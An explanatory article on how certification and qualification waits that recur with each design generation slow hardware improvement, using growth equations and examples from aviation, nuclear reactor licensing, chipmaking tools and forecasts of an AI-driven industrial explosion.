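# Repeated certification delay as a limit on how fast hardware can improve

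## Certification, design generations and doubling time

Certification is the formal approval of a product by a body that neither makes nor buys it. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner, and a utility may not run a new type of reactor, until a public authority has approved the machine, which often takes years. A single wait delays the machine and everything that depends on it by that many years. Repeated certification delay occurs when engineers need each approved machine to design or build the next one, so the wait recurs with every generation and slows the pace of improvement. This matters most for forecasts of very fast industrial growth in which machines build better machines, because such growth depends on short cycles.

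### What certification involves

*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance by an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. Under the definition in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, the assessor must be independent of both the supplier and users' interests in the product. For aircraft and reactors, the independent body is a state authority, and the law requires its approval before the product can be used. A type certificate is an authority's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and an amended type certificate covers a changed version. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), states that a newly developed aircraft type needs a type certificate before it enters operation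 and that a change to an existing type needs its own approval. The certification lag is the time between submitting a design for approval and gaining permission to use it.

Most of the time spent on certification goes into producing evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies. The agency then sets the rules that the aircraft must meet, with special conditions where the design is unusual. For each rule, the manufacturer writes a plan that names the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance. The agency audits the factory, inspects the prototypes and oversees ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer corrects any faults found. The agency issues the type certificate only after these steps, and a separate production certificate covers the factory's ability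 to keep building the same aircraft. EASA describes the demonstration of compliance as the longest phase, and it allows five years for large aircraft projects, which it can extend.

Rework also adds to certification delay. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes how the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reviewed a small reactor designed by NuScale. NuScale applied in December 2016, before it had finished testing a new valve system for emergency cooling. The results of tests run during the review forced design changes and new analysis, which the NRC staff then had to review. The staff had proposed that NuScale answer each written question within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that goal about 70 percent of the time. The staff tracked 29 especially hard issues and still finished within the planned 42 months. Any careful buyer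 would have demanded much of this engineering work, so abolishing the regulator would not recover all the time spent on certification.

Speeding up one part of a review may not bring the decision forward. *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (White and Ponangi, 2024), a study for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing, describes safety, financial and environmental reviews that run in parallel. All three must finish before the final hearing, so the hearing has to wait for the slowest.

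A long review delays a design even when the regulator has staff to spare. A queue forms when designs arrive faster than the staff can review them, and more reviewers can clear it without shortening any single review. According to White and Ponangi, a regulator that approves 50 to 100 reactors a year has 100 to 400 reviews open at any time if reviews last 24 to 48 months.

Many production machines need no state approval, but their buyers still test them before relying on them. Testing by a manufacturer or customer to check that a machine is fit for production is called qualification. Van Gerven (2025), in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, reports a recent example. The scanner, made by the Dutch company ASML, prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The chipmaker Intel checked that it could process 175 wafers an hour and align one layer with the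 next to within 0.7 nanometres. In the formal vocabulary of conformity assessment, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a maker's own statement is a "declaration" and an outsider's is a "certification", but there is no term for a customer's.

In practice, certification and qualification differ in who can decide to stop waiting. Intel could choose to run a scanner that fell a little short of its contract if the chips were worth it, but an airline can't choose to fly passengers on an uncertified airliner. Where no state approval exists, the wait is a qualification lag, which can hold up the next machine just as a certification lag can.

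### Generations and doubling times

A design generation is an improved version of a machine that replaces or builds on an earlier version. The generation cycle is the time from one generation entering use to the next entering use, including design, building, testing and approval. The gain per generation is the factor by which some measure of performance or output rises from one generation to the next. The measure must be stated because a new engine may burn a tenth less fuel but deliver the same thrust.

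A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate *g* per year doubles every ln 2 / *g* years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. At 7 percent a year, the doubling time is about ten years. If each design generation doubles the quantity, the doubling time is the length of the generation cycle.

Two hypothetical industries both start with an output of 1 and double it with each generation. In both, designing, building and in-house testing take two years. One industry waits five years at the outset, perhaps while an authority works out how to approve this kind of machine, and never waits again. The other waits five years for the approval of every generation, and its engineers cannot start the next design until the approval comes through, so its cycle is seven years. A five-year wait is plausible, since the FAA gives five to nine years for certifying a new aircraft type and three to five for an amended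 certificate. The table counts only finished generations and adds an industry with no wait for comparison.

| Year | No wait | Five-year wait, once | Five-year wait in every cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 128 | 16 | 4 |
| 21 | 1,024 | 256 | 8 |

The industry that waits once reaches every level of output five years after the industry with no wait. This one-time delay shifts the growth curve without changing the growth rate, so output still doubles every two years, a rate of about 0.35 per year. A recurring delay lowers the growth rate. The industry that waits in every cycle doubles its output every seven years, a rate of about 0.10 per year, and falls further behind with each generation. It reaches an output of 8 in year 21, after three waits of five years, while the industry with no wait reaches that level in year 6.

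The two delayed industries look identical in year 7, so someone who had seen only the first generation could not tell which kind of delay each one had. If they guessed wrong, their forecast for year 21 would be off by a factor of 32.

The gain per generation matters as much as the wait. If each generation improves output by 20 percent instead of doubling it, output takes nearly four generations to double, which is about 27 years with the recurring wait and under eight without it. Most real industries are less constrained than this example, in which engineers cannot work on one generation while the previous one is under review and the gain per generation is fixed. A company that faces a five-year wait has good reason to save up improvements and submit them together for a larger gain.

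### When the delay recurs

A certification delay recurs only if generation *n* needs approval before it can help make generation *n*+1. It might help as a tool, a component or a source of operating experience, and the need for approval is not equally strict in each case.

Tools are the simplest case. Intel must be satisfied with the new scanner before using it in production, and van Gerven reports that the first such production, of a chip generation known as 14A, should begin in 2027. This becomes a feedback loop only if those chips then help someone build a better scanner. Components are similar. An airliner designed around a new engine cannot enter service before the engine has its own approval, though the airliner's designers can work from the engine's drawings and test results long before that.

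Operating experience is the weakest link between one model's approval and the next model's design. Airliners are not used to build other airliners, so a delay in approving one model can hold back the next mainly by delaying what engineers learn from it and the money it earns. Some of that learning comes before approval. In the FAA process, prototypes fly extensively before the type certificate is issued, and designers get the flight data immediately. Knowledge that only a fleet in service can supply, such as how parts wear over years of use, has to wait. If the next design can do without that knowledge, the certification lag delays each model's entry into service without lengthening the interval between models.

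### Copying a design and improving it

An industry can also grow by making more copies of an approved design. This is replication growth. Improvement growth comes from making better designs, each of which may need approval.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) make a related distinction between machines that replicate themselves and machines that improve themselves. In their simplest case, output is the number of machines, *K*, multiplied by a productivity term, *A*, plus whatever human labour adds. They interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* is fixed, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If *A* rises, the stock grows faster than exponentially; for example, it might double in one year and triple in the next.

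The industrial explosion hypothesis holds that AI-run factories and robots could build more and better factories and robots at a rapidly compounding rate. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the robot stock grows at a constant rate if robot technology stays the same, resource limits aside, and that rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, leaves out improvement and still estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

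Certification affects the two kinds of growth differently. An industry that grows by copying a design waits for that design's certification only once. The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* describes an approval that covers a reactor design independently of any application to build a plant. The approval lasts 15 years, and the holder can renew it for another 10 to 15. One detailed review can therefore serve many plants. Each reactor site still needs its own environmental review, and someone must inspect each aircraft before it receives an airworthiness certificate, but these checks don't repeat the design review.

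Binder argues that slow adoption of AI would at worst delay an industrial explosion, not stop it. The same is true of a single round of certification if the design is frozen. The argument does not carry over to an industry whose growth comes from better designs, a case Binder's calculation does not cover because it assumes no new technology. If robots both multiply and improve, a recurring certification lag would let approved robots keep multiplying at a constant rate but would slow the increase in that rate from better designs.

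A slow approval for every copy would be more serious. A factory that stands idle until it passes inspection cannot build further factories, so the wait adds to the time each round of replication takes. The same wait does more harm when the economy is growing faster, an effect that *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out for construction time.

### Why the question arises for AI

AI can make design work fast and cheap, but the steps that do not speed up then set the overall pace. Similarly, *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that when AI shortens the search for promising drug molecules, clinical trials and regulatory approval come to determine how soon patients get a treatment. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue more generally, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, that "weak links", tasks that improve slowly while others improve quickly, restrain the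 growth explosion that automation would otherwise produce.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates the limit for aviation using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, shrinking a fraction *p* of the total time speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *p*). Duraisamy supposes that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of aviation's bottleneck, which leaves prototypes, physical tests, regulators, supply chains and pilot training, and arrives at a speed-up of about 1.4. The 30 percent is a guess, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. The industry that waits five years in every cycle has a similar limit. If its two years of design and building fell to zero, its cycle would shrink from seven years to five, which is also a speed-up of 1.4. If design and building time fell to zero for the industry that has already completed its only wait,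 nothing in the example would limit its growth.

Robots face a physical version of this delay. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, observe that software spreads almost instantly, while a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Part of that time goes into installing and qualifying precision equipment. AI development may have a similar delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the product. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends imply.

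This argument assumes that the slow steps stay slow. Duraisamy acknowledges that robotic laboratories and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of physical machines, could shorten some of them, and the FAA already lists simulation among the ways to show compliance. In the example, cutting the authority's review from five years to one would reduce the doubling time from seven years to three, a larger reduction than any acceleration of design work could achieve.

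## What the equations say about one delay and a repeated delay

A one-time delay of *L* years reduces output at every later date by the same factor, exp(*gL*), where *g* is the growth rate. If an industry doubles its output every two years, a single five-year delay makes output about 5.7 times lower than it would have been, whether measured in year 20 or year 100.

A recurring delay changes the growth rate *g* itself. Each round of growth takes at least *L* years, so if each generation brings only a small gain, *g* cannot exceed about 1/*L* per year, or 20 percent a year for a five-year lag. With a large gain per generation, *g* can exceed that limit.

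### Separate generations

Suppose each generation multiplies output by a fixed gain *m*. It takes *D* years of design, building and in-house testing, then *L* years of waiting for approval. After *n* generations, output has risen by a factor of *m* to the power *n*, and *n*(*L* + *D*) years have passed. The growth rate is therefore

*g* = ln *m* / (*L* + *D*)

and the doubling time is (*L* + *D*) ln 2 / ln *m*. For a lag of five years, this gives the following doubling times.

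| Gain per generation | Doubling time with two years of other work | Doubling time with no other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.15 | 35 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 7 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

The last column assumes that AI, or anything else, does all the other work instantly. The doubling time is then sure to be at least as long as the lag only if the gain is at most 2, because a larger gain more than doubles output each generation. The growth rate is sure to stay at or below 1/*L* only if the gain is at most *e*, about 2.72. If the other work takes two years, the gain has to exceed 2.64, rather than 2, before output doubles in less than five years.

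The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the gain per generation, so squaring the gain halves the doubling time. An industry that gains 15 percent per generation could halve its 35-year doubling time by raising the gain to 32 percent, whereas an industry that already gains a factor of 10 would need a factor of 100. Better design tools can therefore make up for a long lag fairly easily in an industry that improves in small steps, even if they don't shorten the cycle.

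Firms can also choose how big a step to take. Suppose designers double the performance of the next model every two years while they work on it. If they work for two years and then wait five, performance doubles every seven years. If they work for ten years and then wait five, each generation improves performance 32-fold, which averages to a doubling every three years. The longer step helps only if designers can make steady progress for ten years without using the next machine or learning from it, and if they can, the delay doesn't limit them much.

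Epidemiologists use the same formula. The reproduction number *R* is the number of people whom a typical infected person infects, and the generation interval *T* is the time between one infection and the infections it causes. In *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) show that if all intervals are equally long, *R* = exp(*rT*), or *r* = ln *R* / *T*, where *r* is the epidemic's growth rate. Here *R* replaces the gain and *T* replaces the generation cycle. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, cases in American cities grew by a median of about 0.20 per day, which gives a doubling time of about three and a half days. With a mean interval of 2.85 days, taken from Japanese households, *R* is 1.77. At the same *R*, cases of a disease with an interval of 20 years, roughly that of hepatitis C, would take about 24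 years to double.

Wallinga and Lipsitch mainly work backwards from the growth rate to *R*, which requires knowing how much the intervals vary as well as their average. For hepatitis C, which they take to grow at 9.6 percent a year, *R* is 6.8 if every interval lasts exactly 20 years, but 2.9 if the intervals follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, in which case *R* = 1 + *rT*. Inferring an industry's gain per generation from its growth rate poses the same problem. Wallinga and Lipsitch also prove that, for a given *R* and a given average interval, growth is slowest when all intervals are equal. The formula for separate generations assumes equal cycles, so it somewhat underestimates growth in an industry where some approvals come quickly and others slowly.

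### Continuous growth with a lag

Many industries don't advance in separate generations. Machines leave the factory every week, and each one starts to contribute when its own wait ends. Let *x*(*t*) be the number of machines at time *t*, including those still waiting, and let *a* be the number of new machines that each usable machine builds per year. If every new machine waits *L* years, then

*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t* − *L*)

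where *x*′(*t*) is the rate at which the stock grows. It depends on the stock *L* years earlier because everything built since then is still waiting. Mathematicians call this a delay differential equation. The same equation describes improvement growth if *x* measures performance and only approved machines help to improve it.

To find the long-run growth rate, substitute *x*(*t*) = exp(*gt*). The left side becomes *g* exp(*gt*) and the right side becomes *a* exp(*gt*) exp(−*gL*). Dividing both by exp(*gt*) leaves

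*g* = *a* exp(−*gL*).

The factor exp(−*gL*) is the share of today's machines that already existed *L* years ago and are therefore usable. Without a lag, this share is 1 and the growth rate is *a*. Faster growth partly limits itself when there is a lag, because it increases the share of machines that are too new to use.

Since *g* appears on both sides, ordinary algebra can't isolate it. Multiplying both sides by *L* exp(*gL*) gives *gL* exp(*gL*) = *aL*, and the Lambert W function solves equations of this form. Corless and Jeffrey, in *The Lambert W Function*, define W(*z*) as a number *w* for which *w* exp(*w*) = *z*. If *z* is positive, exactly one such real number exists. It follows that

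*g* = W(*aL*) / *L*.

W is 0 at *z* = 0 and 1 at *z* = *e*. For large *z* it grows roughly like ln *z* − ln ln *z*, which is slower than a logarithm. The table shows the effect of a five-year lag.

| New machines per usable machine per year | Doubling time without the lag | Doubling time with the lag | Share of machines in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 57% |
| 2 | 0.35 years | 2.0 years | 17% |
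| 20 | 0.035 years | 1.0 years | 3% |

Building a hundred times faster shortens the doubling time by a factor of a hundred without the lag, but only by a factor of about six with it.

The doubling time falls below *L* once *aL* exceeds 2 ln 2, about 1.39, and the growth rate exceeds 1/*L* once *aL* exceeds *e*. For a five-year lag, those thresholds correspond to 0.28 and 0.54 new machines per usable machine per year, neither of which is extreme. So 1/*L* is not a strict ceiling here either, but it is still a useful guide to where growth becomes hard to raise. A growth rate of 5/*L* requires an *aL* of about 740, and 10/*L* requires about 220,000. With a five-year lag, 10/*L* means doubling every four months, and each usable machine would have to build about 120 others a day.

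Above the threshold at *aL* = *e*, a small percentage cut in the lag raises the growth rate more than an equal percentage increase in building speed. The derivative of W that Corless and Jeffrey give implies that a 1 percent rise in *a* raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + *gL*) percent, while a 1 percent cut in *L* raises it by *gL*/(1 + *gL*) percent. The two effects are equal when *gL* is 1, which is when *aL* equals *e*. In the middle row of the table, where *aL* is 10, doubling the building speed would cut the doubling time from 2.0 years to 1.6, and halving the lag would cut it to 1.3.

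All of these are long-run rates, and growth in the first few years can be quite different. Suppose an industry has one usable machine when a new method lets every usable machine build 20 a year. For the first five years, only that one machine is in use, while the total stock rises linearly from 1 to 101 as new machines wait for certification. The number in use then rises from 1 to 101 over the next five years and to 5,201 over the five after that. Its growth eventually settles towards a factor of about 30 every five years.

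### What economists found about time to build

Economists reached the same equation by studying "time to build", the interval between investing in a machine or factory and getting output from it. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, finds the idea in Jevons's 1871 work. Kalecki used it in 1935 to explain business cycles, and Kydland and Prescott showed in 1982 that it can amplify the effect of technological shocks on the economy.

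Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, put the delay into a model in which growth never runs out. This is the AK model, in which output is capital, *k*, multiplied by a constant, *A*, with no diminishing returns. It is close to the simplest case in Trammell and Korinek, with human labour left out. In the form that the survey gives, capital changes according to

*k*′(*t*) = *Ã* *k*(*t* − *d*) − *c*(*t*)

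where *d* is the time to build, *Ã* is *A* minus depreciation and *c* is consumption. If people consumed nothing, this would be the equation for machines with a lag. The survey accordingly gives the highest attainable growth rate as the one positive solution of *z* = *Ã* exp(−*zd*), which is W(*Ãd*)/*d*.

The survey cites data from American firms showing that a facility takes about two years to install on average. In an ordinary economy where capital yields a net 10 percent a year, a two-year delay lowers the maximum growth rate only from 10 percent to 8.4 percent. The effect would be much more severe in an industrial explosion. If capital yielded 200 percent a year, the same delay would lower the maximum growth rate from 200 percent to 60 percent.

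Actual growth is below the maximum because people consume part of what they produce. The survey's solution implies that an economy following the best plan grows at (*ξ* − *ρ*)/*σ*, where *ξ* is the maximum rate, *ρ* measures impatience and *σ* measures dislike of uneven consumption. Because impatience is subtracted from the maximum rate, the delay reduces actual growth by a larger proportion than it reduces the maximum. If *ρ* is 4 percent and *σ* is 2, the drop in the maximum from 10 to 8.4 percent lowers actual growth from 3.0 to 2.2 percent. Actual growth falls by about a quarter, the maximum by about a sixth.

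Bambi also proved that such an economy has a single path of steady growth and oscillates as it approaches that path. Fernández and Ruiz, in *Time-to-Build, Growth and Welfare*, show that long-run growth in an AK model depends on how a project's financing is spread over its duration. The same is probably true of certification, because a builder who must pay for prototypes and a factory before the review has more money tied up during the wait than one who can put off paying for the factory until approval.

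A recurring delay doesn't lower long-run growth in every economy. In *Time-to-Build Echoes*, Collard, Licandro and Puch (2006) studied an economy with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Without technical progress, such an economy stops growing at some level of capital with or without a delay, and the delay only lowers that level. In their calculation, a delay of 2 periods reduced the final capital stock by about 5 percent and consumption by less than 1 percent, while a delay of 20 periods reduced capital by 48 percent and consumption by 10 percent. The long delay also produced lasting oscillations after a shock, but with the short one the recovery was almost as smooth as with no delay. The formulas for *g* therefore apply to industries with self-sustaining growth, where *m* or *a* doesn't fall as output rises. If each generation of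 a technology is harder to improve than the last, *m* falls towards 1 and growth slows even if approvals are quick.

### Infinite output in finite time

By contrast, in some models where machines get better at making machines, output becomes infinite at a definite date. The simplest is *x*′ = *x*², in which doubling the stock quadruples its rate of growth. Starting from 1, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. This is called finite-time blow-up. For an equation without a delay, *x*′ = *F*(*x*), a standard test adds up the time needed to pass through every level of output, which is the integral of 1/*F*(*x*) from the starting level to infinity. The solution blows up exactly when that total is finite (Ichida, 2026, *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*). For *x*² starting from 1, the total is 1. For ordinary exponential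 growth, it is infinite. No real industry will produce infinite output, but a blow-up in a model means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

A fixed lag prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time if all of the growth has to pass through the lag. An example is *x*′(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1)², where the lag is one year and *x* equals 1 throughout the year before the start. During the first year, the right side is 1, so *x* rises from 1 to 2. Without the lag, *x* would become infinite at the end of that year. During the second year, the right side is the square of the first year's values, and *x* reaches 4.3. It reaches 13.3 at the end of the third year and 78 at the end of the fourth. Each year's growth adds up finite values over a finite time, so *x* stays finite at every date.

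Growth still accelerates without limit. In successive years, *x* grows by factors of 2, 2.2, 3.1 and 5.9, and its doubling time keeps falling without any lower limit. The same happens with separate generations. If the gain per generation rises from 2 to 10 and then to 100 while the cycle stays at seven years, the doubling time falls from seven years to 2.1 and then to about one. Infinite output would require infinitely many generations, which could fit into a finite time only if the cycles shrank towards zero. For example, cycles that halved each time, from 7 years to 3.5 to 1.75 and so on, would all fit into 14 years. A fixed lag makes this impossible because no cycle can be shorter than *L*.

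A delay no longer prevents blow-up if some of the growth can bypass it. In *A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation*, Ishiwata and Nakata (2022) studied equations in which the growth of *x* depends on both its present value and its value one lag earlier. They proved that, under a condition limiting the influence of the earlier value, the delayed equation can blow up only if it also does so with the earlier value frozen at some constant. Busse (2024) extended the result to growth with random shocks in *Stochastic Delay Differential Equations have blow-up solutions if and only if their undelayed counterparts have them*. If growth depends only on the earlier value, freezing that value makes *x* grow in a straight line, so it cannot blow up. Adding a term such as *x*(*t*)² is enough by itself to cause blow-up. In industry, growth could bypass the lag if a robot maker were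 free to use its newest robots in its own factory while they awaited approval for sale.

A delay can even cause a blow-up if it delays whatever restrains growth. In *Delay-induced blow-up in a limit-cycle oscillation model*, Ishiwata, Ishiwata and Nakata (2018) took a system of two equations that settles into a regular cycle and delayed part of the term that limits its growth. With any delay, however short, solutions from some starting conditions went to infinity. Certification ordinarily delays the new machines themselves, and so delays growth rather than the restraint on it, but limits such as pollution rules or falling prices can also take effect late.

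To prevent blow-up, the lag must also have a minimum length, because a long average is not enough. Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, studied growth that depends on a weighted sum of all past output, with weights that fade exponentially. The most recent output always carries some weight, however long the average delay is. When growth was proportional to that sum raised to any power above 1, output became infinite in finite time for every average delay. An authority that takes ten years on average to certify machines but approves a few almost at once could therefore still allow blow-up, while one that never takes less than a month would prevent it.

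## Overlapping generations, unequal delays and shrinking delays

The formula *g* = ln *m* / (*L* + *D*) assumes that engineers do not work on generation *n*+1 while an authority reviews generation *n*. If they need only the drawings of generation *n*, not the approved machine, they can start the next design on the day they submit generation *n* for review. A new generation then enters service every *D* years, and the growth rate rises to ln *m* / *D*. With two years of work, a five-year lag and a doubling per generation, output doubles every two years instead of every seven. Each generation still waits five years for approval, but the waits overlap, so they delay the series by five years in total.

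### Starting before approval

Extra product lines do not raise the growth rate by themselves. Suppose a company has seven teams that start a year apart, and each needs the best approved machine as a tool for its next design. The company then wins an approval every year instead of every seven years. However, any machine approved in year 21 comes from a team that started in year 14 with the best machine approved by then, so it can be only twice as good as that one. The best approved machine still takes seven years to double in performance, even if the teams share everything they learn.

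Engineers can raise it only by using an unapproved machine or learning from one. Aviation law allows some of this. For one kind of provisional approval, the FAA requires a prototype to have flown for at least 50 hours under an experimental certificate or with the armed forces. The applicant must also give the FAA a report of its own test flights before the official flight tests for a full type certificate.

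Engineers may learn less from a prototype than from an approved machine in daily use, so each generation based on a prototype would gain less. Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if this reduction is large. A gain of 22 percent every two years produces the same growth as a doubling every seven years, so a team that can gain more than 22 percent every two years without the approved machine will improve faster by not waiting for it.

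### When early information is reliable enough

Management researchers have studied this choice within single projects, on a scale of weeks. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) give a simple condition for it in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*. If designers start at time *e* into a test, and the remaining results later require rework that takes time *x*, they save time only if *e* + *x* is less than the length of the whole test. For certification, the cycle becomes *D* + *e* + *x* instead of *D* + *L*. If the authority's main objections are clear after one year and the rework takes six months, the cycle in the example falls from seven years to three and a half. Because the new cycle is shorter than the five-year lag, two generations are sometimes under review at once, and a fault that emerges late in the first may also affect the second.

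Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, modeled when it helps to start later work early, and applied the model to electronic pagers and car doors. An early start helps most when the preliminary information soon settles near its final value and the later work can absorb changes easily. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, studied 140 completed electronics projects and report that overlap helped more when teams could resolve uncertainty early.

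*Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) puts rework at up to half of a firm's engineering capacity. The study followed ten parts of a car's climate control system at a German carmaker, where some engineers worked from a best guess and revised it, while others kept several options open until the information became more certain. Guessing makes sense if rework is cheap and waiting is expensive, and keeping options open makes sense if parallel designs are cheap. A company awaiting a regulator's ruling could keep its options open by preparing a version of its next machine for each likely outcome.

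An early start can even lengthen a project. Lin's *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* simulated the development of a mobile phone that one company designed in Shanghai while another made the moulds in Shenzhen. The mould makers did best to start at once if the companies coordinated quickly. If they coordinated more slowly, design changes kept spoiling finished work, so it was best to wait until day 16.

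Long physical tests are often poorly suited to overlapping with redesign. Tahera and colleagues interviewed eight engineers at a British maker of diesel engines, where most changes emerged late in the tests and led to substantial redesign. One test checks whether the cylinder head resists fatigue by heating and cooling an engine in seven-minute cycles, at least 8,500 times. It takes about 1,000 hours, and the engine stays on the test bed for eight weeks. The engineers said that nothing significant shows up in the first 28 days. If they began the redesign at that point, they expected up to 14 days of rework. That would still be faster than waiting until day 57, but they warned that late surprises could cancel out the time saved. The company often starts the redesign early anyway, because it has to order parts for the next round of tests.

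Tahera and colleagues also simulated a group of engine tests with invented durations. When the tests ran strictly one after another, they took 28.9 days on average. When they overlapped, with a 50 percent chance of rework, they took 24.1 days. Lowering that chance to 20 percent reduced the time by only another 1.3 days. But the overlapped schedule was much less predictable, and the simulation didn't include the further rework that repeating one test can cause in others.

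When production starts before testing ends, a flaw found late costs more to fix, because the maker must alter finished machines as well as drawings. The American F-35 fighter is an example, although the buyer's own testing caused the delay. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon planned to leave some critical deficiencies unresolved until after it had decided on full-rate production. Defense One (2022) reported a GAO warning that every aircraft built before operational testing ended increased the risk of costly refits. The Pentagon was then acquiring up to 152 aircraft a year.

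### Unequal delays

An authority might approve some machines after one year and others after nine. In the continuous model, a single lag gives *g* = *a* exp(−*gL*), where exp(−*gL*) is the share of machines in use. If the lag is a random quantity *S*, that share becomes the average of exp(−*gS*), written E[exp(−*gS*)]. Dividing by *g* gives

1 = (*a*/*g*) E[exp(−*gS*)].

This is a form of the Euler–Lotka equation, which demographers use to calculate a population's growth rate from the ages at which its members have children. Leonhard Euler derived a special case in 1760, and Alfred Lotka derived the continuous version in 1911. Biologists apply it to dividing cells.

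The table gives the solutions when each usable machine builds two new ones a year.

| Wait before use | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years for all | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| One year for half, nine years for half | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| One year for half, no approval for the rest | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| One year for a quarter, no approval for the rest | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
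| Nine years for all | 0.24 | 2.9 years |

The first two rows have the same average lag, but growth is much faster in the second. The slow half contributes almost nothing to the difference, since refusing those machines lowers the growth rate only from 0.571 to 0.567.

*Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) explains the same effect in cells by Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions. At a growth rate of 0.35 per year, a machine that enters use four years early leads to about four times as many machines at any later date as one that enters on time, and a machine four years late leads to about a quarter as many. The two together average more than twice the on-time number, because the early machine adds more than the late one takes away.

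Equal delays give the slowest growth for a given average delay, as Wallinga and Lipsitch found for epidemics. In *Extremal events dictate population growth rate inference*, GrandPre, Levien and Amir (2026) give the minimum growth rate for cells that divide in two as ln 2 divided by the average time to division. They also show that estimates from a limited number of cell lineages drift towards this minimum over long periods and miss the true rate. A forecaster who averages a few approval times could similarly underestimate growth, because a small sample can easily miss the rare fast approvals, which matter most.

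The result depends on holding the average lag fixed. Levien and colleagues point out that growth can fall if the average speed is fixed instead. Suppose half the machines go to an office that takes 10 years and half to one that takes three years and four months. The average speed is 0.2 reviews a year, the same as for an office that takes five years, but the average lag is 6.7 years. Growth is slightly slower than with a uniform five-year lag.

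It also depends on having many machines under review at once. A company that develops its designs strictly one after another has to wait out every delay, so over many generations only the average delay matters. It can get some of the benefit by submitting rival designs. If each has an independent, even chance of taking one year or nine, the first approval comes after three years on average with two designs, and after two years with three.

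Counting generations is misleading when delays differ. The fast route could have produced nearly nine generations by the time the first slow machines enter use in year nine. *The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) derives a general version of the Euler–Lotka equation that converts between generations and calendar time in such cases.

### Permissive countries and lightly regulated machines

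The one-year route could be a country with quick approvals, or a barely regulated class of machine, such as factory equipment that only its buyer tests. In the second row of the table, machines that waited one year build about 99 percent of all new machines. A permissive country could therefore determine how fast world output grows, even if most countries were strict. If it handled a quarter of production rather than half, and all other countries approved nothing, total output would still grow as fast as with a uniform five-year wait.

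This calculation assumes that fast-approved machines are as useful as others. They may not be if strict countries refuse to import them or their products. Their owners would then have fewer customers and less reason to build. If closed markets cut the output of fast-approved machines by three quarters, the growth rate in the second row would fall from 0.57 to 0.27, below the rate with a uniform five-year lag.

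Components are another weak point, because a machine has to wait for its slowest essential part. If every machine on the fast route needs a new part that takes nine years to approve, the whole industry is in the last row of the table. The F-35 has had a milder version of this problem. Its Block 4 upgrades, a large set, need the processing power of new computing hardware called Technology Refresh 3. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* reports that delays in testing that hardware held up deliveries for a year. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, planned to start delivering combat-capable aircraft with it in 2026, three years late.

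A part whose design never changes causes this delay only once. The permissive route is therefore most vulnerable when each generation needs a new version of a part that only a slow authority can approve.

### Rejection and rework

A design may also fail its review and have to repeat the whole process. If an authority passes each submission with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is 1/*p* and the expected lag is *L*/*p*. A five-year review with an even chance of failure takes ten years on average. In a single line of designs where each generation also needs two years of other work, the average cycle grows from seven years to twelve.

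This gives companies a reason to test thoroughly before they submit. If an extra year of in-house testing raised *p* from 50 to 80 percent, the expected lag would fall from 10 years to 6.25. A company that rushes its next design while the previous one is still under review may lower *p* and lose the time it hoped to save.

If many machines are under review, certification slows growth by less than the average delay suggests, because some machines pass at the first attempt. With two new machines per usable machine per year and a 50% chance of failing each review, the growth rate is 0.28 per year. It would be 0.22 if every machine waited exactly the average of ten years.

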